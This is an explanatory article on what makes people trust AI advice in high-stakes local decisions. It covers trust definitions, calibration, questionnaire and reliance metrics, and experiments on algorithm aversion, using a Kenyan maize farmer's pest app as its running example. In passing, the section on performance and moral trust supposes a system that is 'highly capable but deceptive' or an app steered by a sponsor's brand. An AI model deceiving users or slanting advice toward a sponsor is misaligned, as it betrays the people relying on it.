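# What makes people trust AI systems in high-stakes local decisions

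## What does it mean to trust an AI system with a high-stakes local decision?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Earlier research on trust in machines covered autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. The same questions now arise for the chat apps and scoring tools that advise farmers on pesticides, clinicians on treatment, caseworkers on families and citizens on public services. People can trust these systems too much or too little, so the subject includes both what makes people trust AI advice and whether that trust is justified.

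In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a maize farmer in Kenya whose field has fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae devastate crops across Africa. She turns to an AI chat app, speaks to it in Kikuyu and photographs the maize leaves. The app identifies the pest and recommends a chemical spray she cannot afford.

Her decision is high-stakes because a mistake is expensive and hard to reverse. If she buys the wrong product, she loses the money, the larvae keep eating while she finds out, and she can't undo the spraying. The decision is local because the right answer depends on which pests are present, which products the country permits, what the nearest shop stocks and what she can afford. Pethe notes that American farmers have crop insurance, soil surveys and a credit system built for them, and a recommendation that makes sense with that support may be useless without it. She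 also has few other people to ask. Kenya has roughly one public extension officer (an adviser who brings agricultural research to farmers) for every 5,000 farmers. Pesticide dealers also give advice, but they earn money from what they recommend.

The farmer is a person seeking advice, who makes the decision herself and bears the result. An extension officer who checks the same app before a round of farm visits is a frontline worker, like a clinician or caseworker who uses a system to advise or decide about others. The officer's mistakes fall mostly on someone else, but the officer also has a supervisor and a professional reputation to think about. The affected person is someone like the patient, the labourer who carries the sprayer, or the family whose file a caseworker runs through a scoring tool. Affected people may never see the system. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, points out that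 people who never chose to hand a task to AI are still vulnerable to it. High trust among clinicians is not evidence that their patients trust the system, because patients may only be able to judge the clinic.

An app like the farmer's usually runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to answer questions. On its own, the model answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or true of another country, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step. When the farmer asks her question, software searches a chosen collection of documents, such as a ministry's list of permitted pesticides, and passes the relevant extracts to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those extracts. The answer can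 still be wrong if the list is out of date, the search picks the wrong extract or the model misstates the right one. *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* argues that large language models differ in kind from pocket calculators, and that people overtrust them because the signals they rely on are distorted.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is whether a system deserves trust, whatever people think of it. Reliance is acting on the system's output, with or without trust. The farmer would be relying on the app if she bought the spray, possibly with serious misgivings, because no officer is coming and she can't put off dealing with the larvae.

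Much of the research on AI borrows its definition of trust from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss with bad news. People also cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when someone powerful would punish a betrayal. Similarly, if farmers rely heavily on an app in a district with no extension officers, their use is weak evidence that they trust it.

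In the same model, three qualities make a party seem worth trusting. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. A perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. A pesticide dealer may know sprays well and deal honestly, but a farmer still has reason to wonder whether the dealer would ever tell her to buy nothing. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, since people can learn about it from third parties, while benevolence takes time to show.

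Their model describes trust between two people, and it assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapted the idea to machines. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a piece of automation, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. It replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). For the farmer, performance is whether the app can tell armyworm from other damage, and process is how it gets from a photograph to a product name. Purpose is whether the designers built it to save maize or to sell a brand, so trusting the app still involves judging the people behind it.

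Lee and See also strictly distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from use, which is an act. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not switch it on because there is no time or it isn't worth the effort. A researcher who infers trust from use, or a lack of trust from disuse, will mistake the effects of workload and time pressure for the operator's attitude.

### From what a system is like to what people do

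*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) organises its review of the field around six principles. One is that people infer trust from what they notice about a system, so engineers can make software reliable but cannot build trust into it. Another is that trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct. In the usual model, a system's actual trustworthiness influences how trustworthy people perceive it to be, that perception produces an attitude of trust, and the attitude leads to trusting behaviour, though any of these steps can fail to lead to the next.

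People's trust in an automated system doesn't always match how reliable it is. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting its automated navigation system after it malfunctioned. They didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

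People may also think well of a system without being willing to depend on it. Two farmers can rate an app's ability to spot pests equally highly, but the one who is wary by temperament may still refuse to risk a harvest on it. Mayer and colleagues called this temperament the propensity to trust and treated it as a stable trait. The difference between rating a system highly and being willing to depend on it is hard to observe because many questionnaires combine "Is it reliable?" and "Do you trust it?" into one score.

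Trusting advice doesn't always lead to acting on it. The farmer in Pethe's story can believe everything the app tells her and still not spray because she can't afford to. Conversely, Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much after advice from either. Records of real conversations do not settle how trust relates to action because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users type next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions.

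Trust in AI concerns both performance and morality. Performance trust is confidence that a system is capable and reliable, while moral trust is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust requires only that people judge the machine as though it had morals, whether or not it does. A system can be highly capable but deceptive, or designed with good intentions but unreliable. If the farmer learned that a pesticide manufacturer had paid for the app, she might still believe its diagnosis but stop trusting its choice of product.

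Everett and colleagues call trust "agent-specific", meaning that how much each kind of trust matters depends on the system. In one preprint covering 20 AI systems, perceived performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and perceived morality was stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones. This suggests that moral trust should matter more for a tool that scores families than for one that identifies pests, though that is an inference rather than a finding. A global survey of 48,340 people found respondents more willing to trust AI in healthcare than AI in human resources or generative AI (systems, such as chatbots, that produce text or images). A single figure for "trust in AI" is therefore a poor guide to how much people trust the AI used in a particular clinic or farm.

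Trust also varies between individuals and cultures. One systematic review put average trust at about 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues warn that such gaps may partly reflect who answered and how people in different countries use rating scales. The reasons behind the scores can also differ. In a comparison of American and Indian participants with similar overall trust, the Americans trusted less when they felt that algorithms overlooked what was distinctive about them. This concern is relevant to any decision that depends on the details of a person or place.

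The last of the six principles is that people have their own motives for trusting. In a die-rolling experiment, participants behaved less honestly when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. In a simulated drone strike, people with AI assistance felt less responsible for the outcome. Frontline workers have a clear motive of this kind. A caseworker may follow a risk score without much faith in it because they can point to the score if the case goes badly.

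### The objection that only people deserve the word

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. In their view, people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but trust exists only between beings that have motives and obligations. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", a claim that *Keep Trusting* discusses.

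Ryan starts with trust between people, in which one person is confident that another will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. AI can meet all of those conditions. But trust also carries the possibility of betrayal, and it involves a belief that the other person acts from goodwill or a sense of obligation. Passengers are disappointed when a lift breaks down, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. AI has no goodwill, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. People can still predict what it will do from its past performance, but Ryan thinks prediction falls short of trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on his behaviour without trusting him.

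Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* compares AI systems with cars. A car does not drive differently because its owner trusts it, and a recommendation algorithm does not improve because a viewer trusts it, whereas the people in a hospital can respond to their patients' trust. More recently, *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) follows the philosopher Katherine Hawley in holding that trusting someone to do something includes believing that they have a commitment to do it. The paper defines honesty through trust and concludes that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

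Everett and colleagues reply that whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust is a separate question from whether people treat it as if it could. The evidence suggests that people do. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". Ryan responds to a similar argument that such trust exists but is misplaced, and that it helps companies dodge responsibility for what they build.

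The reply and the objection can both be right, because the reply describes what people do and the objection concerns what a machine can give back. The farmer's willingness to depend on the app at some risk is a real state of mind, and it affects what she does whether or not the app can return it. The objection still holds for responsibility, because if the advice ruins her crop, only the company or ministry behind the app can answer for it.

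### Calibrated trust, and why more is not always better

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See used "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) similarly connects "incorrect" levels of trust with misuse, abuse or disuse of the technology. The matching terms for behaviour are over-reliance (following incorrect advice), under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) and appropriate reliance (following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice). There are many related terms, including "appropriate trust", "warranted trust" and "justified trust", which are all keywords of a review by Mehrotra et al. (2024).

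A made-up example shows why raising trust can do harm. Suppose 100 farmers consult the app, which gives 80 of them good advice and 20 bad advice. The good advice is followed by 60 farmers and the bad advice by 5. A publicity campaign then makes everybody more trusting, and those numbers rise to 75 and 15, which means 15 more good decisions and 10 more bad ones. If a bad decision costs a farmer more than one and a half times what a good one saves, the farmers as a group are worse off than before, although a survey would show that trust had risen.

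For this reason, Everett and colleagues argue that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it. They cite studies of people over-trusting AI when making risky financial decisions and when telling enemy combatants from civilians. In the University of Zurich's *Enough With Trust!* (2026), Patricia Kahr and Abraham Bernstein go further and criticise the field for making trust its default measure and goal. Calibrating trust also cannot settle whether AI should be used in the first place. Everett and colleagues observe that even if an AI system could teach and mark as well as a human teacher, it would not follow that schools should use it in a teacher's place.

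A person's trust in a system can be well calibrated on average and still not tell them whether to rely on a particular answer. A farmer may know that an app is right four times in five, for example, without knowing whether today's answer is wrong. Lee and See define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity as whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. With high specificity, the farmer might accept the app's identification of armyworm, which she can compare with what she sees on the leaves, but hold off on its choice of spray until she has checked the price and whether the product is legal in Kenya. A reassuring logo on the opening screen could raise her trust in both answers, but it would not help her tell which one to doubt.

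## How is trust measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers who study trust in AI either ask people in questionnaires how much they trust a system or measure their reliance on it by watching whether they act on its output. Neither method shows whether people rely on the correct outputs unless the researcher also knows which outputs were correct.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from the groups. Some express trust ("I am confident in the system") and others distrust ("The system is deceptive"). Respondents rate each one from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12.

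Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. The answers fell into two related groups, which roughly matched the trust and distrust statements. If trust and distrust are separate, a single average can mislead. A farmer who finds an app reliable but suspects its owner's motives would get a middling score, and so would a farmer with no strong feelings. However, the split may only reflect the reversed wording of the distrust statements.

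McGrath and colleagues also checked whether scores change with how good a system is. In January 2023 they recruited 270 people in the United States through an online panel. Each person read a short scenario about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. Half read about a system that performed well and half about one that performed badly. People trusted the good system more, by 1.6 standard deviations for the car and 1.9 for the other two. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. A second study of 270 people varied the system's integrity instead and replaced the medical app with a flight-booking one. The differences ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

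Twelve statements are too many to put to a nurse after every recommendation, so the researchers also produced a three-item version. Its statements cover whether the person is confident in the AI assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, scores on the short version also differed between good and bad systems, whether the fault was in performance or integrity. But none of the three statements mentions honesty or motives, so a clinic that saw its staff's scores fall would have to ask them what kind of fault they had noticed.

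In the two larger studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in how willing people said they were to follow the system. This is limited evidence of how people would behave, because participants only read about the systems and had nothing to lose. They also rated their trust and their willingness to follow the system in the same short survey, so part of the link may just come from people keeping their answers consistent. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions and call for studies of actual behaviour.

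Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. One review that McGrath and colleagues cite counted 30 scales for trust in technology, besides many single questions written for one study. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 questionnaire studies of trust in AI and found that 13 gave no clear definition of trust. Nearly all the questionnaires covered competence or reliability, but only 24 studies covered qualities such as benevolence and care. A pesticide app with a hidden sponsor could score well on a questionnaire about competence and badly on one about benevolence, and researchers would report both scores as "trust".

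A scale written for one country may also leave out what matters to people in another. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item scale developed from a pilot survey, 68 interviews with students and teachers at a high school, and a main survey of 934 adults. The answers formed three related dimensions. "Instrumental" trust concerns what the system can do, "relational" trust concerns how well it responds to the person, and "transparency-grounded" trust rests on explanations, traceable sources and the chance to check. Relational trust has no obvious counterpart in the three-item American version.

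The interviewees also talked about privacy, copyright, accountability and the stakes of the task. Lai and colleagues treat these as considerations surrounding trust, so they are not among the scale's dimensions. But these considerations could easily determine whether a caseworker or a patient depends on a system at all. The survey respondents had an average age of 29, and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. The scale also covers generative AI in general, so a high score would not show that an older farmer trusts a particular app to choose a spray.

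Trust scores do not measure skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) makes this point about the Trust in Automation Scale. It also pools three studies, with 2,765 people in total, and reports a correlation of just 0.055 between how much people thought they knew about AI and how they did on a test. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. All three studies came from one research programme and used German-speaking adults, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. It is still a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks frontline workers whether they feel able to spot the system's mistakes.

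### When stated trust and behaviour differ

Studies that record both attitudes and choices find a much weaker link between them than the vignettes suggest. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. The tasks and questions differ from those of McGrath and colleagues, so the drop from 70% to 18% does not exactly measure the gap between intention and action. Still, it suggests that a manager who knows only the survey results will misjudge how often many individual workers follow the AI's advice.

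People can rely on a system less or more than their reported trust suggests. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or see a high risk. In the study of moral advisers, people trusted the AI less than human advisers but shifted their judgements about as much in response to its advice.

In high-stakes work, the more worrying mismatch between stated trust and behavior is when people say they have become cautious but rely on the AI as much as before. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. Only one deliberately introduced AI errors, and in it reliance fell less than trust ratings did. In another, raising the risk changed stated trust more than actual reliance. Six studies are a small base, and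 some of the risks were hypothetical. But if the pattern holds in a hospital, managers who surveyed staff after a run of bad recommendations could conclude that staff were being cautious when they were still accepting most of what the system produced.

### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

Behavioural measures avoid asking people to describe themselves, but they have their own problems. Some researchers have borrowed the trust game from experimental economics. One player sends money to a second player, who decides how much to send back. The amount the first player sends is used to measure trust. In the AI version, a program replaces the second player. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so it is unclear what a person is trusting the program to do.

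Most experiments on AI advice use a more direct method, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice. The switching rate is the share in which participants change their answer after seeing the advice. The agreement rate alone overstates the AI's influence, because people would have given many of the same answers without it.

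When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a farmer plans to use 40 kilograms of fertiliser on a field, an app recommends 60, and she settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way towards the app's figure. A value of 0 means she ignored the app, and a value of 1 means she adopted its figure. The value is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. If her first estimate already matches the app's, the value is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

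The formula doesn't include the amount the field needs. If the right amount was 45 kilograms, the farmer started 5 kilograms too low and ended 10 too high. Her weight of advice would still be 0.75, the same as if the app had been right. Agreement and switching rates also measure how much the advice influences people, but not whether it improves their decisions.

### Telling good reliance from bad

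A researcher needs the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer to judge whether reliance was appropriate. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses these to calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who are wrong at first switch to the right answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who are right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

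An extension officer might have to decide whether each of 100 fields needs spraying. For each field, the officer answers yes or no, reads an app's answer, and then makes a final decision. Experts later establish the right answers.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the officer does | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the shared answer | 50 |
| Only the app | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
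| Only the officer | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 75 |

Relative AI reliance is 21 out of 30, or 0.70. Relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. The officer makes 75 correct decisions, against 60 without the app, so the advice helped. But an officer who always followed the app would have got 80 right, and one who always knew which of the two answers to believe would have got 90. In the other 10 cases, neither answer was right.

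The officer falls short of 80 because the officer defers to the app almost as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. The officer switches in 70% of the cases where only the app is right, and in 60% of the cases where only the officer was right at first.

An overall rate of reliance would hide this. The officer follows the app in 27 of the 40 disagreements. Someone who followed it in a different 27 could have made anywhere from 67 to 87 correct decisions out of 100, depending on which ones they picked. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that research on AI-assisted decisions often conflates how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are.

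The example also treats every mistake as equally harmful. If abandoning a right answer for a wrong one did three times as much harm as ignoring good advice, the officer would do better than blind obedience with the same 100 decisions. The officer ignores good advice nine times and abandons a right answer six times, for a total harm of 27. Blind obedience would mean abandoning all ten right answers, for a total of 30.

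An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows the value of keeping the two rates separate. They asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Among those who received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Unlike the imaginary officer, these participants tended to stick with their own judgments, and on average they did slightly worse after seeing the advice than before. However, the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although its usual accuracy was 86%. It isn't unreasonable to doubt such an adviser, and the rates might be quite different with a better one.

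In the same experiment, trust scores from the questionnaire did not reflect a difference in behavior. People who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched to its correct answers more often, in 38.9% of cases, but their average trust score was 4.40 out of 7, against 4.45 for the group without explanations.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports another experiment, in which explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with another style of explanation and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A combined score could have shown an improvement, a decline or no change, depending on how often the AI was right.

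*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make people better at catching the AI's mistakes, the skill that matters most when errors have serious consequences. Participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

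### Why studies are hard to compare

Researchers don't agree on which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three approaches. Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only whether the final decision was right, regardless of the person's first answer. Ten used the rates from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a "dominance" view, which also starts from the person's first answer and measures whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

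The choice between the two approaches can change the result a great deal, even for the same person. The traditional approach counts over-reliance whenever the imaginary officer's final decision repeats the app's mistake. The app is wrong in 20 cases, and the officer ends up with its wrong answer in 16 of them, or 80%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the ten cases in which the officer had made the same mistake independently, because nobody can tell whether the officer was relying on the app. That leaves 10 cases, and the officer ends up with the app's wrong answer in 6 of them, or 60%. For under-reliance, the traditional approach gives 9 out of 80, or 11%, while theirs gives 9 out of 30, or 30%.

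Whether to count the ten shared mistakes depends on what the study is measuring. They belong in a count of the app's errors that end up in the field, because the crop suffers whoever made them first, but not in a measure of how the advice affected the officer's judgement. A study that reports all four numbers in the table lets readers work out either figure.

We also learn little from the experiments about the people who make high-stakes local decisions. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, often crowd workers doing short online tasks for pay. Seven of the experiments used simulated AI rather than a working system. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure one-off interactions, but a clinician who uses a tool every day has months to learn how it behaves. These studies don't show whether an experienced extension officer would be better than a crowd worker at noticing a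 bad recommendation, or would be so used to the app that they overlook the bad ones.

Most of the metrics also fit generative AI poorly, because they assume one right answer that a person accepts or rejects. A chat app may give the farmer a diagnosis, a product, a dose and a spraying date in one paragraph. She might accept the diagnosis, buy a cheaper product and wait for rain. A researcher could score each part separately, but would have to decide what counts as a part and how much each matters. Raees and Papangelis found that work on metrics for this kind of output has barely begun.

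### Reliance as a decision problem

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the experimental results. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers often trace the errors to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

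They separate how often someone follows the AI from how well that person chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The imaginary officer does so in 27 of 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 0.675. Someone who always chose correctly would do so in 30, a level of 0.75. By this definition the officer slightly under-relies on the app, despite accepting its answer in six of the ten disagreements where it was wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance here describe a person's overall rate of following advice, while in the other metrics the terms describe single decisions.

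The framework then compares four scores. With one point for each correct decision, the officer's would be:

- 80 for the baseline (R₀), the better of always following the app and always following the officer's first answer.
- 90 for the benchmark (R), the expected score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information and picks one of the two answers each time. This assumes that the information is good enough to separate right from wrong advice perfectly.
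- 87 for the best score possible at the officer's own reliance level (Rᵐ), which would mean following the app 27 times and being right to do so every time.
- 75 for what the officer actually achieved (B).

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark, R − R₀, is the most that combining the officer and the app could add. Here it is 10 points, and Guo and colleagues divide two kinds of loss by it. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and equals (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), or 0.3. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions, and equals (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀), or 1.2. So four-fifths of the officer's shortfall comes from choosing the wrong occasions to defer, and persuading the officer to trust the app more would address only the remaining fifth.

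Guo and colleagues found the same imbalance when they reanalysed a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Bansal's team had given people AI advice on questions from the American law school admission test and suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. The participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling people like them the AI's average accuracy might bring their overall reliance closer to the ideal without helping them much on any particular question.

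Another reanalysis covered an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI consistently outperformed the participants. Even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the study had little chance of showing whether people and AI can do better together. This benchmark shows how much good judgement could have achieved. If nothing in the farmer's photograph or the app's answer distinguishes the app's good advice from its bad advice, she can't fairly be blamed for failing to tell them apart.

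The framework assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit the farmer who settled on 55 kilograms of fertiliser. It also requires people to give their own answer before seeing the advice, which can change what they do next. In a third reanalysis, of an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants who committed to a first judgement had a reliance level closer to the ideal than those who saw the AI's recommendation straight away. Few farmers write down a diagnosis before they open an app, so experiments that require a first answer may make people's reliance on AI look closer to the ideal than it is in ordinary use.

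### What a system in use can record

Outside the laboratory, usually nobody records the person's first answer, and the right answer may never be known. A farmer who sprays one product doesn't find out how another would have worked. An organisation that runs an AI system can instead log what users do with it, but each kind of record can be interpreted in more than one way.

A clinician who overrides a recommendation might think it was wrong, or might agree with it but find that the pharmacy has run out of the drug or that the patient refuses it. A low override rate could reflect confidence, haste or a wish to have the score to point to if something goes wrong. Edits are also ambiguous. An extension officer who rewrites a draft message may be correcting an error or putting sound advice into the words that local farmers use, and one who sends a draft unchanged may not have read it.

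Clicks on a cited source can indicate doubt, though an officer might also open the document to show it to a farmer. Return visits can indicate approval, but some people come back because the first answer failed. Lai and colleagues note that people may also use a technology because it is convenient, their organisation requires it or they have no workable alternative.

Software can combine such records into a single trust score, but the score depends on the designers' choices. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates how much its user trusts it during a conversation, and tried it in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. Their formula combines the user's own ratings with whether the user accepts each output, and gives acceptance about 85% of the weight. Someone who accepts an answer reluctantly will therefore score nearly as high as someone who is convinced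 by it. Ding and colleagues say that the system never observes a user's actual trust. They also rejected heart rate as a substitute, because it reflects stress but not necessarily trust.

Compulsory use makes the records even harder to interpret. If a child welfare agency requires caseworkers to open a risk score before they close a file, the log will show that all of them use it. If they also need a supervisor's signature to override the score, overrides will be rare whatever they think of it. If the agency then dropped the signature rule, overrides could double in a month without any change in trust.

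An organisation can get closer to measuring appropriate reliance by checking a random sample of cases. Specialists who haven't seen the final decisions could judge whether the system's advice was right, and the organisation could then compare how often staff overrode good advice with how often they overrode bad advice. If the two rates are about the same, staff are not telling good advice from bad, whatever their trust scores. The method is slow and takes up specialists' time, and the specialists will disagree on some questions. It also works only where the advice can be checked. If an agency steps in because the system predicted that a child would come to harm, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

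Nearly all of these measures concern the person using the system. The family in the caseworker's file doesn't accept, edit or override the system's output, so someone has to ask them whether they trust the system or the people who use it.

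## How do accuracy and visible errors change trust?

People judge an AI system's accuracy by a stated figure, its results over many cases, or a single mistake they notice. Experiments show that all three affect trust. A stated figure matters most before people have experience of the system, and one serious mistake can outweigh a good record. In local decisions, though, people often never find out whether the advice was right, so they have to judge the system in other ways.

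### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers in the United States to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants gave a first answer, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

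People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people told a lower figure or none. Halfway through, a screen showed each participant their own score on the first 20 cases and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy still mattered after that, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, but those stakes are much smaller than the loss of a harvest.

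In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues varied how many of the first 20 cases the model got right. When it got all 20 right, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had read 60%. When it got only 55% right, the two groups no longer differed detectably. A third experiment compared the records directly and found that people followed the model more often when its record was better, whatever accuracy figure they had read. The stated figures were further apart this time, at 50% and 90%, and reading the higher one still had some effect even after a poor record.

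People also seemed to compare the model with themselves. In the first experiment, people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score only 80% still followed it more afterwards. Only 3.4% of participants had matched its score, so nearly everyone saw that the model had done better than they had. But people who had read 90% and then saw 55% did not clearly increase their trust, even if they had scored below 55% themselves.

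Yin and colleagues warn that a few cases are a poor guide to a system's usual performance. Suppose an app gives farmers good advice 80% of the time and its mistakes are random. About a third of farmers who ask it five questions will get no bad advice, and about a quarter will get bad advice at least twice. Those two groups could form opposite opinions of the same app from their own experience.

A stated accuracy figure can also raise trust when it shouldn't. In an experiment on detecting deception, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that any statement of accuracy made people trust the machine's predictions more, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two possible answers. The effect almost disappeared when people also saw the 50% explained as a frequency. So an accuracy figure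 on an app's opening screen may reassure people simply by being there.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined why people choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. One group first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their bonus on ten new students.

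The model was more accurate than the participants, missing by an average of 22 percentile points on the ten new students, compared with their 27. But people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern also held when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, and in a task where the model's error was about half that of people.

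Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice of 163 pounds and let them guess again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average of other people's guesses. The weight of advice (how far someone moves towards the advice, from 0 to 1) averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so relying on the advice helped. The label had a similar effect on forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and predictions of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the result of the romance experiment expected people to prefer human advice.

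Both results can hold because nobody in the photograph experiment had seen the algorithm make a mistake. The control groups in the 2015 studies hadn't either, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups also chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them once they see errors.

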